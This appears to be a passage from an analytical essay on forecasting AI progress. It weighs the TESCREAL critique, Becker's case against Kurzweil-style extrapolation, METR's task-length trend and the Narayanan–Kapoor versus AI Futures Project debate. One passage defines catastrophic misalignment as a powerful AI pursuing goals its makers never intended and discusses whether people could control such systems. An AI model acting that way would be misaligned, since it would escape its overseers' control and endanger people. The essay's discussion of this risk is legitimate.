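In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres explains that they needed the acronym because the same people kept turning up in several movements. The main example is Bostrom, who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Center for Effective Altruism.

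Gebru and Torres published their full argument in a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with at least human ability across most kinds of mental work, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they add that systems as poorly defined as AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Torres writes in *TESCREAL* that the race between companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic "emerged out of" this movement.

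None of these claims is about a curve. In the conversation, Torres defines singularitarianism by Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, not by Kurzweil's law. TIME reports the pair's view that the ideologies have links to "debunked pseudosciences like eugenics", which is a different criticism from Modis and Horgan's objections to Kurzweil's methods and his faith in the Singularity. Gebru comes closest to criticizing a forecast when she asks whether Yudkowsky had expected the singularity in 2023. Torres replies that this was a long time ago.

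*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives the paper a broader meaning, citing it among works that dispute the motives, values and "scientific standing" of claims about AGI. But even if AGI is a vague goal, METR can count how many software tasks a model completes without defining AGI.

There are other versions of the argument. *The Singularity Prophets* (Current Affairs, 2020) describes how Kurzweil popularized superintelligent machines and credits Bostrom with "legitimizing" the intelligence explosion as a threat. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat warnings of doom and promises of utopia as two kinds of hype about the same product. On the other side, Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* calls the TESCREAL bundle "a loosely connected group of beliefs" and questions whether the label tells us anything.

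Knowing that a forecaster belongs to the movement is of little help in judging their forecast. Torres divides the movement into accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who think it probably will. If members disagree this much about the danger, membership can't explain why any of them chose a particular probability. But they do share the belief that very powerful AI is possible and may come soon, so their agreement on that point deserves less weight.

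### Becker and the end of every exponential

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker (2025) criticizes the inference itself, including Kurzweil's milestones, his use of Moore's law and his chain of S-curves. Toward the end, he introduces Yudkowsky and his followers as Kurzweil's "intellectual successors", who fear that something worse than the Singularity is approaching "with exponential speed". He doesn't discuss METR's time horizon or Epoch AI's compute series in the chapter, so readers have to work out how far his objections apply to those measures.

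His objection that memory favors recent milestones doesn't apply to METR's chart. The chart covers models released since 2019, and METR tests them instead of choosing events from memory. He illustrates the objection with a game from the author Chuck Klosterman, in which players try to name a real person from each century, working backward, and most get stuck somewhere before 1500. He also lists milestones that Kurzweil left out, including gunpowder, Newton's physics and the railroad.

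Becker's more general objection is that every exponential trend ends. He writes that to extend one indefinitely is "to confidently assert exactly what won't happen". His best example is the record for human speed. For thousands of years nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse, at about 35 miles an hour. Steam trains matched that speed by 1830. Cars, aircraft and rockets then raised the record until May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour, which was still the record when Becker wrote.

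From 1830 to 1969 the speed record rose about 700-fold, doubling about every 15 years. If that trend had continued, somebody would have traveled at nearly 350,000 miles an hour by 2025. Successive technologies kept the growth going, as Kurzweil's theory requires, until no new one could go much faster at a price anyone would pay.

This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a new paradigm always turns up in time. It is weaker evidence against a short forecast, because we can know that a trend must end without knowing when. METR's trend needs 7.4 more doublings to get from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, and the speed record doubled more times than that before it stopped. Forecasters who expect an early ceiling also make mistakes. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected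 use to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States, it has reached about 92 per cent and is still rising.

Becker also cites a 2022 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Brasília, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in weather prediction, protein folding, the search for oil, chess and Go. These results don't necessarily mean that growth in training compute will produce disappointing progress, because whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Roughly the same progress looks linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index and exponential on METR's chart. Neither scale measures how much a given gain is worth in practice, which is what matters.

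His remark that Moore's law was "a decision" applies more directly to today's graphs. Executives kept Moore's law going by planning for it and spending enormous sums, and they could have chosen not to. Growth in training compute depends even more on such choices, because rising budgets are its largest cause. A forecaster who extends that trend is also predicting what companies and governments will decide.

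### When a graph's origin is evidence

The more readers can check a claim themselves, the less its source should matter. Rejecting a doubling time only because of who calculated it is an example of the genetic fallacy, since the figure is right or wrong whoever calculated it. But it is sensible for readers to consider the source when they can't check the figure themselves.

Outsiders such as ErnestScribbler and Fithian reworked METR's time-horizon data, so a reader who distrusts METR can look at their results instead. But METR's assessment of Anthropic, its other main product of 2026, rests largely on internal data that outsiders can't see. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgment and independence, which makes questions about its staff and funding relevant.

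**Shared funding.** Cotra and Davidson both produced their forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Gebru says in the Truthdig conversation that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Money from people who worry about AI doesn't make a forecast false, but it can make several forecasts less independent than they look. If *n* forecasts are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as

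n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent forecasts. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.8. A hundred such forecasts would be worth only about two independent ones.

The formula doesn't show the direction of the shared error. Cotra underestimated the pace of AI, though someone suspicious of Open Philanthropy might have expected her to exaggerate it. Over five years, the measured rate would produce about 230 times as much effective compute as the rate she assumed.

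Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that Bostrom kept more of the older argument than he admits. He took his dates from surveys of experts, but they say ideas about the Singularity were widespread among those experts, so the surveys may have hidden Kurzweil's influence instead of removing it. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, and in one survey only 31 per cent of those invited replied.

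These are good reasons to doubt that the sample represented AI researchers in general. They don't show how the respondents arrived at their dates, since a researcher could expect human-level AI by 2040 without having seen one of Kurzweil's charts. The same objection is harder to make against METR, because a program passes or fails a test regardless of what the tester believes about the future, although beliefs can still affect which tasks METR includes.

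A forecasting method's past errors are relevant to anyone who uses it again, even if they have no connection to the earlier forecasters. This method's record goes back further than von Neumann. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

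Adams, von Foerster and Kurzweil all assumed that growth rates would keep rising. An ordinary exponential would have predicted computing per dollar far better than Kurzweil's accelerating formula did. This record therefore counts more against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* than against METR's straight line, even though both are called "exponential graphs".

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

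The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach sceptical conclusions without arguing from the graphs' origins. Their *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) objects that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, not which new abilities it will gain. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and that nobody has a sound way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

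*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a point-by-point reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The two sides agree that progress will be gradual in the sense of having no sudden jump. The AI Futures Project argues that gradual progress can still be dangerously steep, and compares it to the slopes of Mount Everest.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two ways to support a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a hand from the cards in the deck. An AI catastrophe has no past cases to count and no precise model, so the published probabilities are personal judgments, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

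Such differences matter for policy. Suppose a safety measure would certainly prevent a catastrophe and costs 1 per cent of what the catastrophe would destroy. The measure is worth the cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. If some forecasters put that probability at 0.1 per cent and others at 10 per cent, calculating the expected loss doesn't settle whether to adopt the measure, because the result depends on which forecasters we believe.

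Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. In this scenario, a powerful AI pursues goals its makers never intended. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. They consider nuclear war different because further observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

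The AI Futures Project replies that estimates for nuclear war are hardly more objective. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. A forecaster could start from a rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but would have to abandon it if a leader announced an attack on television.

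This is a good objection to the distinction between the two kinds of risk. It shows that governments already have to plan for some dangers using poor estimates, but it doesn't make the AI estimates any better supported. The AI Futures Project itself accepts that the AI case is harder and says the difference is one of degree.

The dispute about probabilities mostly doesn't affect the trend lines. METR's chart shows how models performed on tasks, not how likely a catastrophe is. Someone can accept METR's doubling time and still reject every published estimate of extinction risk, because those estimates also depend on claims about what goals AI systems will have and whether people can control them. Kapoor welcomed METR's new tasks, which suggests that he judges its measurements on their merits.

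Narayanan and Kapoor challenge extrapolation more directly with an argument about speed. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play games such as chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because each step had to be safe on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or institutions.

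The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours. It attributes the delay in self-driving cars to how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, which may improve. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because a teenager starts lessons with about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. Still, it does show that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades of road testing.

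Both sides also have to guess where the ceiling on AI's abilities lies. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit of what is possible. The AI Futures Project answers that an observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits as the limit of forecasting ability, and an observer in 2010 would have taken the best individual amateurs. Modis had the same trouble, because a ceiling is very hard to locate while the trend is still below it. But Narayanan and Kapoor have at least named tasks that can be used to test their prediction, which their critics should welcome.

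### The "safe uncertainty fallacy"

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argues that sceptics draw the wrong conclusion from a graph's faults. He describes a "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people reason that no model is certain to be right, so the future is uncertain, so they can go on believing that everything will be fine. He accuses many critics of Cotra's report of this mistake. They correctly noticed that her forecast could be wrong, but assumed that it could only be too early, when it now looks too late.

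The table shows how doubt can make an early date more likely. It assumes that the date of human-level AI follows a normal distribution and measures uncertainty by the standard deviation.

| Median forecast | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival before 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 5 years | 2% |
| 2045 | 15 years | 25% |
| 2075 | 15 years | 0.4% |
| 2075 | 30 years | 9% |

A reader who keeps 2045 as the median but trusts the model less should raise the chance of AI arriving before 2035 from 2 to 25 per cent. But a fault in the graph may also be a reason to move the median. If someone expected AI in 2045 only because of the graph, and would otherwise have guessed 2075, rejecting the graph lowers the chance of an early arrival unless the earlier forecast was very confident. Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't mean safety, but that isn't a reason to trust a faulty graph.

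Alexander also lists several criticisms he considers bad. One is that forecasters put AGI so far in the future that nobody can check their dates. Another, an old suspicion about Kurzweil, is that they put it close enough that they will live forever. Forecasters can't be doing both at once, and if a critic can explain any date by a bad motive, the date isn't evidence of one.

He is less fair when he includes on the same list the complaint that probabilities are meaningless and hide ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor's version is more careful, since they explain what would give a probability a foundation. The AI Futures Project also accuses them of treating great uncertainty as safety, but it admits that this is its own interpretation and that they do not explicitly recommend ignoring such risks.

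Both the AI Futures Project and Becker use the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The AI Futures Project quotes a column from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections, while "base-raters" thought that the world rarely changes so fast. Becker recalls finding a graph on Twitter in the first weeks of that year that implied hundreds of thousands of American cases by the end of March. He couldn't find a mistake in it but still found the forecast hard to believe, and a few weeks later it had come true.

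The person who posted that graph used a pseudonym, so Becker had no reputation to go by and could only examine the reasoning. That was enough because everyone understood how an infection spreads, and the curve measured what people feared. AI forecasters have a harder task because they extend a measure of success on software tasks, then have to argue that this success will carry over to other work and that the resulting systems would be dangerous. The AI Futures Project concedes that some alarms turn out to be false, such as the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910.

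### Does Kurzweil's reputation cause the distrust?

The fact that many people distrusted Kurzweil and many distrust AI safety graphs doesn't show that one attitude caused the other. The best evidence for a connection comes from Fisher and Severini, who quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He wrote in 2007 that most AI researchers in universities and industry were "deeply skeptical of the sort of optimistic rhetoric and perspective" found in Kurzweil's book. Goertzel was describing colleagues he knew, not reporting a survey. He also wrote this five years before AlexNet and more than a decade before METR's chart, so it isn't evidence of what researchers think of that chart.

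Fisher and Severini also show that later authors took care to keep their distance. Besides Bostrom, they discuss DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who distances himself from singularitarianism in *The Coming Wave* (2023) but still presents exponential progress as inevitable. This suggests that some authors thought the association would lose them readers, though they may simply have disagreed with Kurzweil, as Yudkowsky did about Moore's law.

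Fisher and Severini worked from published texts and did not survey or interview anyone about Kurzweil. Their evidence can show how arguments passed from one author to another, but not why a reader distrusts a particular graph.

Some of the distrust is older than Kurzweil's fame. The philosopher John Searle published his argument against machine understanding in 1980, ten years before Kurzweil's first book. Other sceptics give reasons unrelated to him. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years because he thought longer forecasts were too uncertain. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress that people in policy debates often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a "marketing ploy" by companies. The investor Marc Andreessen, a technology enthusiast, suspects that some people who warn about AI want regulations that would protect their businesses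 from competitors.

Gebru gives the most direct account of distrust, and hers didn't begin with Kurzweil either. In the Truthdig conversation she says effective altruism first put her off more than ten years earlier, when somebody described it to her as using data to give money away efficiently. Later an acquaintance told her that even a tiny chance of AI wiping out humanity outweighed every other problem, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous but could ignore it while its supporters were on the fringe of her field. She became more concerned when they began to fund large AI companies. In this account she objects to a way of reasoning about tiny probabilities and to the power of the people who use it.

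The objections Marcus, Davis and Naam raised to METR's chart follow the same pattern, and they would be just as strong without Kurzweil's curves.

Kurzweil also has prominent admirers. Becker reports that Bill Gates called him the best person at predicting the future of AI, and that Google co-founder Larry Page personally invited him to join the company in 2012. The investor Jurvetson, despite his remark about the knee of the curve, calls Kurzweil's extension of Moore's law "the most important thing ever graphed". Such readers might find a new graph more convincing if it resembles Kurzweil's charts.

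Kurzweil's reputation may also have affected trust indirectly, even if few of today's sceptics think of him when they look at a graph. Fisher and Severini think universities share the blame for the poor state of the debate, because scholars dismissed long-range questions about technology and left them to people outside academia. If this is right, Kurzweil's reputation helped to keep careful critics away from the subject. Forecasters then developed their methods without the discipline of academic publication. Many forecasts since Cotra's have appeared as blog posts and online reports, which gives academics a further reason to distrust them.

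An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same chart of task lengths, credited to METR for one group, Kurzweil for another and a national statistics office for a third, and ask how much they trust a two-year extrapolation. A fourth group could see METR's name and a short account of its links to effective altruism. If trust was much lower only when the chart was credited to Kurzweil, his reputation would matter but would not have spread to METR. If trust was equally low in every group, people would be reacting to the extrapolation itself.
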